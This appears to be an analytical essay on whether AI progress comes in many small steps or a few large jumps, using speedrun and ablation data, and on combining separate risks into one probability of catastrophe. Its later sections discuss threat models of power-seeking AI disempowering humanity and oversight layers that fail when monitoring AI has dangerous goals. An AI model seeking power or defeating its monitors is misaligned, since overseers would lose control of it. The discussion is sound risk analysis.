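Suppose 100 independent contributions a year each raise the natural logarithm of AI's efficiency by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their total averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so efficiency grows 7.4-fold in a typical year and between 6-fold and 9-fold in about two years out of three. Four independent contributions averaging 0.5 each, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would give the same typical growth but a range of 2.7-fold to 20-fold. If the 100 small contributions had a correlation of just 0.1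 with one another, their range would widen to between 3.8-fold and 14-fold.

Progress can be smooth in this sense without being slow or exponential. A growth rate that rose steadily every year would count as smooth, because a forecaster could predict the change.

### Hanson on lumpy innovation

The economist Robin Hanson defends the first two premises with evidence from other fields. Research generally finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and he sees no reason for AI to be "lumpier" than other fields, though he accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons. The dispute matters to him for safety because, if progress is not lumpy, many AI systems of similar ability will exist at once, and controlling the values of a single leading system will not be enough.

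Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. The program surpassed its predecessors at the board game Go without using what people had learned about the game. Hanson replied that any skewed distribution occasionally produces a large value, so one big advance should barely change anyone's estimate of the distribution, just as one big earthquake is little evidence of how common big earthquakes are. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

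Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether a field's progress is unusually lumpy. If we divide each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines follow almost the same curve, which is roughly lognormal. A field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually lumpy citations, and Hanson predicted that machine learning's citations would not be unusually lumpy. He acknowledged that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance, in which case every field would have a similar curve. A lognormal curve is also compatible with very concentrated progress. In the earlier example of 25 multiplied factors, the best 10% of projects produced 59% of the output.

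Yudkowsky's more serious objection accepts that contributions are small but holds that they can still have large effects. In a 2021 debate with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano about Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. For example, the first nuclear reactor was very nearly the same machine an hour before it sustained a chain reaction. Chimpanzees, by his reckoning, have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. He also noted that AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, contained little that was new and still broke the trend in computer Go.

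This is an objection to the premise that effects multiply. In Sandberg's model, nine of the ten ideas are worth nothing without the tenth, however small each idea is. Yudkowsky's examples show that such thresholds exist, but they are hand-picked and don't show how often technologies encounter them.

### Christiano on crowded fields

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select for the ability to build things, so that ability could change abruptly even though the traits under selection changed gradually. AI developers, by contrast, compete to make their systems useful. When many well-funded groups are searching for the same improvements, one of them usually makes each improvement soon after it becomes possible, so a slightly worse system should come before any extremely capable one.

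He expressed this as a prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from having much effect before then.

ChatGPT probably had close to a billion weekly users by the time of Epoch AI's 2026 review of software progress, well before any system like the one Yudkowsky feared. This rapid adoption fits Christiano's picture better, but it does not rule out a later threshold, and world output has not yet doubled within any four-year period.

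The argument from crowding depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. In 1919, anyone who defined the field as shipbuilding, which was crowded, would not have expected an aeroplane to break the record for crossing the Atlantic. Afterwards, a defender of the argument could say that the field was really fast transport across oceans, and that few people had been working on flying there. If defenders can redraw the boundary after every jump, no jump can count as evidence against the argument. Its users can make predictions with it only if they define the field in advance, which is hard in AI because a useful method may come from statistics, chip design or search engines.

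### Other reasons for a smooth trend

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found the smoothness of AI progress puzzling, since machine learning seemed to have had few important advances and each should have caused a spike. He listed several possible causes:

- A system may have many parts that different people improve at the same time. Greenblatt doubted that this describes the design of AI models, which is fairly uniform, but thought it might describe the hardware and software used to train them.
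- There may be many discoveries of low impact, even if they all concern one component.
- Progress may depend on how much researchers know, and people may learn at a steady rate.
- Some unidentified factor that many fields share may keep them all steady.

The first two causes match the premises of the smooth-progress argument. The other two produce the same smooth graph because one steady cause controls everything else. Growing computing power could be such a cause. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a smooth trend has many independent causes, and has to look at the contributions themselves.

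### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, provides unusually detailed data on individual contributions. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model that predicts a fixed sample of web text to a set accuracy. They may change almost anything except the data. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the first 21 records, from a starting time of 45 minutes in May 2024 to 2.93 minutes in January 2025.

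The twenty steps between them made training 15 times as fast, an average speedup of about 15% per step, though the median was only about 9%. Four of the steps account for half the gain on a logarithmic scale, so even this contest, which seems ideal for small improvements, depended heavily on a few larger ones.

The biggest step combined four changes to the model's design in one submission, and would have looked like four modest steps if contestants had submitted them separately. Another large step cut the time by 30%, but the contestant mainly had to switch to FlexAttention, a newly released programming tool. The number and size of contributions depend on how people package them, as with the key ideas in Sandberg's model.

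With help from an AI model, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified 77 training-speed records that 36 contributors to a contest had set by March 2026. Training was then 31 times as fast as at the start. METR attributed a factor of 21 to shallow or moderately difficult changes, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

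The contributions came in bursts rather than independently at a steady rate. Nobody set a record between 6 June and 4 October 2024, and then eleven came in just over seven weeks. A Poisson process with a constant rate would almost never produce a gap that long. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months. Contestants build on one another's code and presumably join when the contest is attracting attention, so one record makes another more likely.

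*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes a later and much larger improvement, which cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in October 2026. The method uses n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words or word fragments, to look up hints for the model. The table shows the effect of including the new record.

| Period | Time at start | Time at end | Speed-up | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
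|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min | 2.93 min | 15.3 | 45% |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 3.00 min | 1.43 min | 2.1 | 12% |
| March to October 2026, before Brunborg | 86 s | 39.9 s | 2.2 | 13% |
| Brunborg, October 2026 | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 6.0 | 30% |

(The contest changed its timing rules after the 21st record, which is why the second row starts at 3.00 minutes.)

The 76 steps up to March 2026 made training about 4.6% faster on average, so Brunborg's single step equalled roughly 40 average ones. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had estimated from interviews that a 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work. At that rate, achieving the same gain in 1% steps would have taken about 2,900 hours. But the jump looks minor when measured in seconds saved, because the first record after the baseline saved about 25 times as much.

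Most of the listed records from the rest of 2025 cut the time by less than 3%, so anyone who had studied them would have had good reason to call progress in the field smooth. The field was also fairly crowded. The new method is a small example of the boundary problem, because it drew on an older idea that the contestants had mostly not been pursuing, which was to look information up instead of storing everything in the model.

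The jump may matter less for large models. Jordan admits that some speedrun methods are unlikely to work at larger scales. The October 2024 code sped up training of the small model about 3.5 times, but when he applied it to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many, that model cost 2.5 times less to train than the standard version. Small steps can also matter more than they first appear to. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, made the speedrun only 26% faster when it first appeared, but developers later used it to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

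The list of records also omits failed attempts. Two of the most active contestants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. A smooth series of records can therefore result from a very uneven series of attempts.

### Removing innovations one at a time

The speedrun covers two and a half years at one small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used experiments to study a longer period, 2012 to 2023. Its baseline was the LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was common before 2017. That year researchers introduced the Transformer, which processes the words of a passage together during training and underlies today's language models.

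The researchers started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one feature at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Using a modern method to keep the network's internal signals at a stable size, and applying it before each layer instead of after, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a better way of representing word order by 1.44, and a change to the function inside each layer by 1.17. The choice of schedule for the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference.

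These gains support the premise that most contributions are small, but not the premise that their effects multiply. The separate measurements for four of the features multiply to 3.55, but reversing all four at once made only a 1.33-fold difference. For the whole change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

The paper suggests an explanation by analogy with cars. Putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car would probably make it perform worse than the original Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't fit the engine. Someone who tested one old part at a time would overestimate how much each new part had contributed. Sengupta's tests of five published improvements gave more support for multiplying gains, with only small interactions between them. The two findings are compatible, because some sets of methods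 fit together better than others, but they show that multiplying gains from separate papers is unsafe without testing the combination.

### Gains that grow with computing power

All the innovations in these tests together gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding generous allowances for data and other methods that the experiments did not cover still left the small-scale total below 100-fold. An earlier statistical estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues put the total for the period at about 22,000-fold.

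Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit grows with the computing power used in training. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. After they subtracted the error that no model can avoid, the Transformer's error was proportional to C^−0.093 and the LSTM's to C^−0.067, where C is training compute, so the Transformer's advantage grows with C. To reach one level of error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower level, the Transformer needed roughly 27 times as much compute as before, and the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the Transformer.

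The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase into the size of the model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that size and data should grow about equally. The choice made little difference in the range that Kaplan's group had tested, but the mistake became more wasteful as developers used more computing power.

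When the paper extends these patterns to the computing power of 2023, the total gain comes to about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates their results across about five orders of magnitude in compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain in every version, so the finding that the gain is concentrated in a few changes is better supported than the estimate of its total size.

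Such innovations violate the assumption of independence. Suppose an innovation's advantage doubles every time compute grows tenfold. If compute grows 1,000-fold, the advantage grows eightfold, even if nobody invents anything new, and effective compute grows 8,000-fold. If compute grows only 100-fold, the advantage grows fourfold and effective compute grows 400-fold. A tenfold shortfall in compute therefore becomes a twentyfold shortfall in effective compute. Having several such innovations does not make progress any steadier, because slower growth in compute would weaken them all at once.

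Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. The paper describes a hypothetical series of modern models that use the same methods but are each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 relative to a modern Transformer. A forecaster who extends the first trend may therefore be predicting gains over an outdated technology.

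*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to that paper, applied the same distinction to the speedrun before Brunborg's record. None of the speedrun's methods clearly had benefits that grew with scale. Some, such as carefully tuned settings, may work only at one model size. Speedrun data are therefore most informative about the kind of innovation that contributed least to the frontier.

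### Scale, shared methods and secret sauce

Experiments can isolate the effect of a method, but they cannot test techniques that companies have not published. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for the effects of such techniques in the results of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. (Neil Thompson also worked on the removal experiments.) The paper used each model's training compute, release date and developer to predict its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

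Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. Depending on which models were included, methods shared by the whole field explained 3–10%, methods specific to one developer explained 14–34%, and differences between individual models explained 32–47%. The last category includes everything the calculation could not attribute, such as specialised training and luck.

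At the frontier, compute mattered far more than shared methods. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model at the start of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. The top model's compute grew by a factor of almost 5,000, while shared methods raised effective compute by a factor of 7.5, making the growth in compute about four times as large on a logarithmic scale.

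Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range could be 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

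The 3–10% share for common methods describes differences between models, and a method that everyone adopts at the same time creates no such difference. If every developer became ten times as efficient in a single day, models released afterwards would still differ only because of their compute and their developers' private methods. The factor of 7.5 is therefore a better measure of shared progress.

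The calculation also assumes that a shared method multiplies effective compute by the same amount at every scale, and the removal experiments are evidence against this. Almost all language models of that period were Transformers. If compute was so productive partly because Transformers use it well, some of the gain attributed to scale is due to the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017. The 88% share for compute here and the 88% share for two scale-dependent innovations in the earlier paper may therefore partly describe the same gains. As with the request-handling program that one change improves twofold and another threefold, the gains multiply, so there is no unique way to divide the credit.

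Developer-specific methods have a similar overlap. They include training a small model on text produced by a larger one, but the calculation counts only the small model's own compute. Some of the apparent advantage of a company's methods may therefore come from compute that someone used earlier on a larger model.

### How far the studies agree

Epoch AI's review collected estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given ability is falling. For the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, most estimates suggest a yearly reduction of about 3-fold to 20-fold, and their combined error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch's best guess, which includes later stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

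The studies' central figures look far apart mainly because they measure different things:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Small models, with data and size held fixed | 1.6 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Models at the compute frontier, mostly excluding better data | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods and data, 2023 to 2024 | A little over 3 |
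| Epoch AI | All training improvements, including data | 10 |

The estimates rise as they cover more sources of improvement, but this difference in coverage doesn't make them all correct. Epoch's figure implies that DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, was about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Epoch finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms are.

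Its preferred explanation is a combination of scale dependence and better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often artificial text aimed at the tasks they care about. DistilBERT, a small model trained from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, again not counting the compute used to train the larger model. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes less to better data. It estimates that better text alone has produced a gain of 2 to 4 times since GPT-2, and suggests that using data better, for example by not repeating the same text many times, mattered more.

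The studies mostly agree that many methods give small gains, which together fall well short of the total. Most of the rest comes from growth in computing power and a few changes that become more valuable with scale, and data is the largest unknown. The studies are not fully independent, because overlapping groups of researchers wrote several of them and Epoch relies heavily on the removal experiments for its account of scale. Epoch concludes that scale dependence makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, because it adds to the possible bottleneck in computing power.

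### What a steady trend can reveal

Costs have fallen steadily too. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the original NanoGPT code, calculated that matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026 (Willison, 2026). That is a 600-fold fall, or about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware became roughly ten times cheaper per unit of computing power, so better software and data account for the remaining factor of about 60, or 1.8-fold a year. But we can't tell from two end points, or even from a perfectly straight line between them, whether that factor of 60 came from many small changes or a few large ones.

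Computing power has also grown by a fairly constant factor each year. If it grows fourfold every year, a graph of efficiency against time has the same shape as a graph of efficiency against the logarithm of compute. Suppose efficiency triples each year, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. One forecaster might attribute the tripling to a steady supply of small, independent ideas, and another to one old innovation whose benefit grows with scale. The past trend cannot show which of them is right.

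The two forecasters disagree when compute growth changes. If it slows from fourfold to twofold a year, the first still expects efficiency to triple each year and predicts that effective compute will grow sixfold. The second expects efficiency growth to slow too, to about 1.7-fold, and predicts that effective compute will grow 3.5-fold. After three years, the first forecast is 216 times today's level and the second is about 42 times.

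A partial test of this kind already exists. Epoch noted that AI abilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which counts against explaining everything by scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later published the company's measurements of how well its models predict unseen text before the later stages of training. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that these measurements barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI's models still became far more capable during the flat period, which Zvi attributes almost entirely to the later stages of training and to models that reason before answering.

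An index of overall ability would not have shown this change of cause, just as overlapping S-curves can produce a straight line. The measurements are imperfect, because OpenAI used a small amount of test text and changed how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact. If the shape is right, progress since 2023 has come from at least two large sources in turn, even if each consisted of many smaller changes.

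Experiments that vary one factor and hold the others fixed would give better evidence. The speedrun, for example, fixes hardware and data. But a test at one scale cannot identify an innovation whose benefit appears only at another scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in the smallest runs, and another method might perform worse than its rival at that scale but better with a thousand times the compute. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models will therefore find many small contributions but may discard a large one that works only in larger models.

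## Combining separate risks and safeguards into one probability of catastrophe

A sudden jump in AI's abilities would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes. People who worry about this may want to know the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. There are no past cases to count, so forecasters usually estimate the chances of separate dangers, steps or safeguards and then combine them.

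If ten independent dangers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If a catastrophe instead requires ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, its probability is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, which is lower even though each step is likely.

Eliminating one of the ten dangers lowers the risk only from 18.3% to 16.6%, while blocking any one of the ten steps reduces it to zero.

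Independence matters much more for the ten steps than for the ten dangers. The total risk from the dangers must lie between 2%, if they always occur together, and 20%, if no two ever do. But a forecaster who knows the probability of every step, but not how the steps are connected, can only conclude that the chance of all ten happening is between 0% and 80%.

### Risks that continue over time

A danger with a 2% chance of destroying humanity each year would leave a 13% chance of surviving a century, so an estimate of risk has to specify a period. Hazard rates make it easier to account for the period when a danger is ongoing. If two independent dangers have hazard rates of 0.1% and 0.2% a year, the rates add to 0.3% a year, and the chances of surviving each danger multiply. Over a century, the chance of surviving the first is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and the chance of surviving the second is e^(−0.2),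 or 81.9%, so the chance of surviving both is 74.1%.

Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, drew survival curves for humanity like those actuaries draw for individuals. He distinguished state risks, which continue as long as the world stays in some condition, from transition risks, which occur once. Asteroid impacts are a state risk, and the first use of a dangerous new technology could be a transition risk.

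Reducing a state risk early helps more than reducing it later. Halving the 0.3% annual hazard rate today would raise the chance of surviving the century from 74% to 86%. If people waited fifty years, they would have to eliminate the risk to reach 86%.

The date of a transition matters only if the transition changes the other risks. A single 10% risk lowers the chance of surviving the century from 74% to 67%, whether it comes in year 10 or year 90. Sandberg suggests that people may want to postpone such a transition indefinitely. With a transition that also cuts the continuing hazard rate to a tenth, the chance of surviving the century is 85% if it happens in year 10 and 68% if it happens in year 90. Delaying it from year 10 to year 20 would improve the odds only if the extra decade cut the risk of the transition itself from 10% to below about 7.5%. Anyone arguing about whether to delay powerful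 AI therefore needs to estimate the risks it might remove as well as those it would create.

A constant hazard rate, however low, makes eventual extinction certain. But if the rate falls quickly enough, humanity could survive indefinitely. For example, if the rate starts at 0.3% a year and falls by 1% of its value each year, the hazard over all future time adds up to 0.3, which leaves a 74% chance of never going extinct. Sandberg's post suggests that growth could lower the rate in this way, because a larger or more widely spread population is harder to wipe out.

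Evidence from other species only partly supports a constant extinction rate. Sandberg cited a finding that rates stay roughly constant within families of organisms, but also a study of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures, in which the rate rose from 8% per million years for young species to 17% for old ones. New technologies could raise humanity's rate much faster than that. He thought too little was known to produce a sensible mortality table for humanity.

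### Chains of necessary steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the risk of one kind of catastrophe by 2070. His six premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. These systems can also plan and understand what power over people would let them do. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

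| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
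| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Raising the first five probabilities slightly, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the product, and few people could confidently say which set of numbers was better. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

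He treats the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if some premises were false. Someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used a longer chain to forecast a technology rather than a disaster. They entered the paper in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges' own probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45%. The paper counted AI as transformative if it could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and was in large-scale use by 2043.

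Their first two steps were inventing the algorithms (60%) and finding a way for AI to learn faster than people (40%). AI then had to cost less than $25 an hour to do a person's work (16%), robots had to be cheap and capable (60%), and chip and electricity production had to grow hugely (46%). The last five percentages were the chances that progress would not be derailed by regulation (70%), delays that AI itself caused (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) or severe depressions (95%). Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%.

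This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Forecasts from late 2026 generally put highly capable AI much sooner than a 0.4% chance by 2043 would suggest, although many concern intellectual work and do not require cheap robots. Good news about software would also do little to change the chain's total. Setting both software steps to 100% raises the total only to 1.7%, and it reaches 10% only if the cost step is also set to 100%.

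Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. Their ten factors have a geometric mean of 58%, which would have to be 79% for the product to reach even 10%.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the multiple stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's objections and replies to them. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win.

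Yudkowsky's main objection is that forecasters multiply the wrong probabilities. They should estimate the probability of each stage assuming that all the earlier stages succeeded, and those successes may be strong evidence that their original view was wrong.

Suppose a candidate must pass six tests. A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the candidate is weak and a 20% chance that the candidate is strong. A weak candidate has a 40% chance of passing each test, and a strong one has a 90% chance. The overall chance of passing any one test is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives a 1.6% chance of passing all six. The correct figure is 11%, because a strong candidate will probably pass them all. After seeing five passes, the forecaster should give the candidate an 87% chance of passing the sixth test. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely change their minds this much when they only imagine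 the earlier passes.

The second objection is that a chain can leave out alternative routes. If a goal depends on better hardware and better software, more progress in one may make up for less in the other. Suppose the two are independent, and each is equally likely to be ahead of or behind what the goal requires. The chance that both are ahead is 25%. But if a lead in one can cancel an equal lag in the other, and leads and lags of the same size are equally likely, the chance of reaching the goal is 50%.

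Yudkowsky also objects that people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages. For example, a stage with a true probability of 90% might consist of three smaller ones, each of which should get about 97%. Someone reluctant to go above 90% would give each of them 90%, making the combined probability only 73%.

Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and he replied partly because Yudkowsky had used that estimate as a particularly bad example. He pointed out that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw no alternative route likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He accepted that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, and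 that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman defended the method more generally by pointing out that businesses often predict sales by estimating how many customers will complete each step of a purchase. He thinks this works much better than guessing the final number. But businesses can usually measure these numbers, whereas nobody can observe many attempts to control a superhuman AI.

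Carlsmith replied that using fewer premises carries its own risk, since a short argument can make it hard to see how many conditions it requires. Some outcomes do need many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't prove that another is better. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their steps were general enough to allow for different routes, and that they had taken care to condition each step on the others. In their view, progress towards transformative AI would speed up the construction of chip factories but also make war and regulation more likely. Conditioning can lower some probabilities and raise others, so a long chain does not necessarily underestimate the overall probability.

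### Listing conditions for survival

Nate Soares, whose model is the disjunctive example in *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, reaches a much higher estimate, putting the chance of disaster above 90%. In his model, humanity's survival requires researchers to solve the technical problem of making AI safe, the organisations that build it to recognise and use a real solution, and the wider world to give them enough time. Failure at any of these could be fatal.

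The choice between listing conditions for catastrophe and conditions for survival matters because people tend to give middling probabilities whatever the question. If someone lists six conditions that must all hold for catastrophe and gives each an independent 50% chance, the risk is 1.6%. If the same person does this with six conditions for survival, the risk is 98.4%. Either list can be valid, and consistent probabilities would give the same risk with both. But when people give middling probabilities, a longer list makes the outcome that requires every condition seem less likely.

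Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated. A society competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He remains pessimistic because he thinks society is not very competent. The disagreement is then more about how competent society is than about the rule for combining the chances, and adding more conditions would do little to settle it.

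Carlsmith tried to guard against the effect of wording by rewriting his argument. One version had three premises instead of six, and others listed ways things could go well. All gave a risk of about 5%. This is weak evidence that the wording made no difference, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent. A better test would give each version to a different group of people who had not seen the others.

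### Four layers of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, also begin with survival, but their list contains alternatives, any one of which would be enough. They describe four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
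- People can reliably detect and disable AI systems that want to destroy humanity.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes that this reverses the usual debate, in which people assume that humanity will survive and ask what might go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising arguments for risk. Their calculation gives a less alarming result than this approach might suggest, because a catastrophe requires all four protections to fail.

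They compare the protections to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens only if a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If there are four layers and each has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance of working, the risk is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. These last two risks differ by a factor of 6,561, but the corresponding chances of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of about three.

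Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must also be more than 75% confident that one of the other two layers will work. But the paper considers thousands of years and counts a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction, so its figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070.

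The calculated risk also depends on the number of layers. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list might leave out other ways to survive, which would make the calculated risk an upper bound. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in a reply to their critics, and are willing to add a fifth layer, in which safe AI systems restrain dangerous ones. If this layer also had a 50% chance of working, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%. They doubt that many plausible ways to survive are missing, so they do not expect the overestimate to be large.

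Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks the number of missing layers makes any single figure unreliable. If a forecaster adds one 50% layer for "other survival stories" and then discovers that it contains four stories that each deserve 50%, the risk falls to 0.39%. This is the multiple stage fallacy applied to survival, since listing more ways to survive makes catastrophe look less likely.

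### Links between the layers

Grossi also argues that the four layers are not independent, and that a forecaster who overlooks this will underestimate the risk. People would probably use AI to monitor powerful AI. If the monitoring systems have dangerous goals, oversight that relies on them fails too. Grossi supposes that half the 50% chance of successful oversight comes from methods that need safe AI. Once the third layer has failed, only the other half remains, so oversight has a 25% chance of working. The risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%.

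A ban is also one way to keep AI under control, but it is no longer available once the second layer has failed. Grossi therefore divides oversight into three equally likely kinds: those that need safe AI, those that rely on a ban, and those that need neither. Only the last kind could still work at the end of the chain. Its chance of working is 16.7%, which makes the risk 10.4%.

These calculations are better as warnings than as estimates. Cappelen and colleagues had already defined their 50% for oversight as the chance that it works after everything else has failed, so anyone who really meant that number has no reason to change it. The adjustment applies to people who chose 50% because they had no idea, and it depends on dividing oversight into equally likely kinds, which Grossi admits is a controversial way to assign probabilities. The results also depend on his other assumptions, such as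 that safe AI would guarantee successful oversight. If it did, methods that need safe AI would account for the whole 50%, and the risk would be 12.5%.

Trying to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. Grossi gives the example of a ban that reduces safety research but fails to stop AI, leaving people with outdated methods of control. Cappelen and colleagues describe the opposite problem, where a safety tool prevents an accident that would have persuaded governments to ban dangerous research. Suppose such a tool cuts the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 40%, but raises the chance of no ban from 50% to 60%. The total risk falls only from 6.25% to 6%.

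### When one cause defeats every layer

The Swiss cheese calculation gives a much higher probability of catastrophe if one cause can make all the layers fail together. For example, intense competition between countries might prevent a ban, rush the work of making AI safe and discourage anyone from shutting down a dangerous system.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared cause that defeats all four layers, and each layer still fails 50% of the time overall. In the other 90% of cases, each layer must then fail independently with probability (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 44.4%. The risk of catastrophe is

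0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444⁴ ≈ 13.5%,

which is more than twice the 6.25% for independent layers. Someone who tested each layer separately would see the same 50% failure rate in both cases and have no sign of the difference.

The first layer fails 50% of the time, but the second fails 56% of the time when the first has failed. When all earlier layers have failed, the probability of failure rises to 64% for the third layer and 75% for the fourth, because each failure makes it more likely that the shared cause is present. Using a conditional probability of 50% for every layer assumes that earlier failures provide no evidence about whether later layers will fail.

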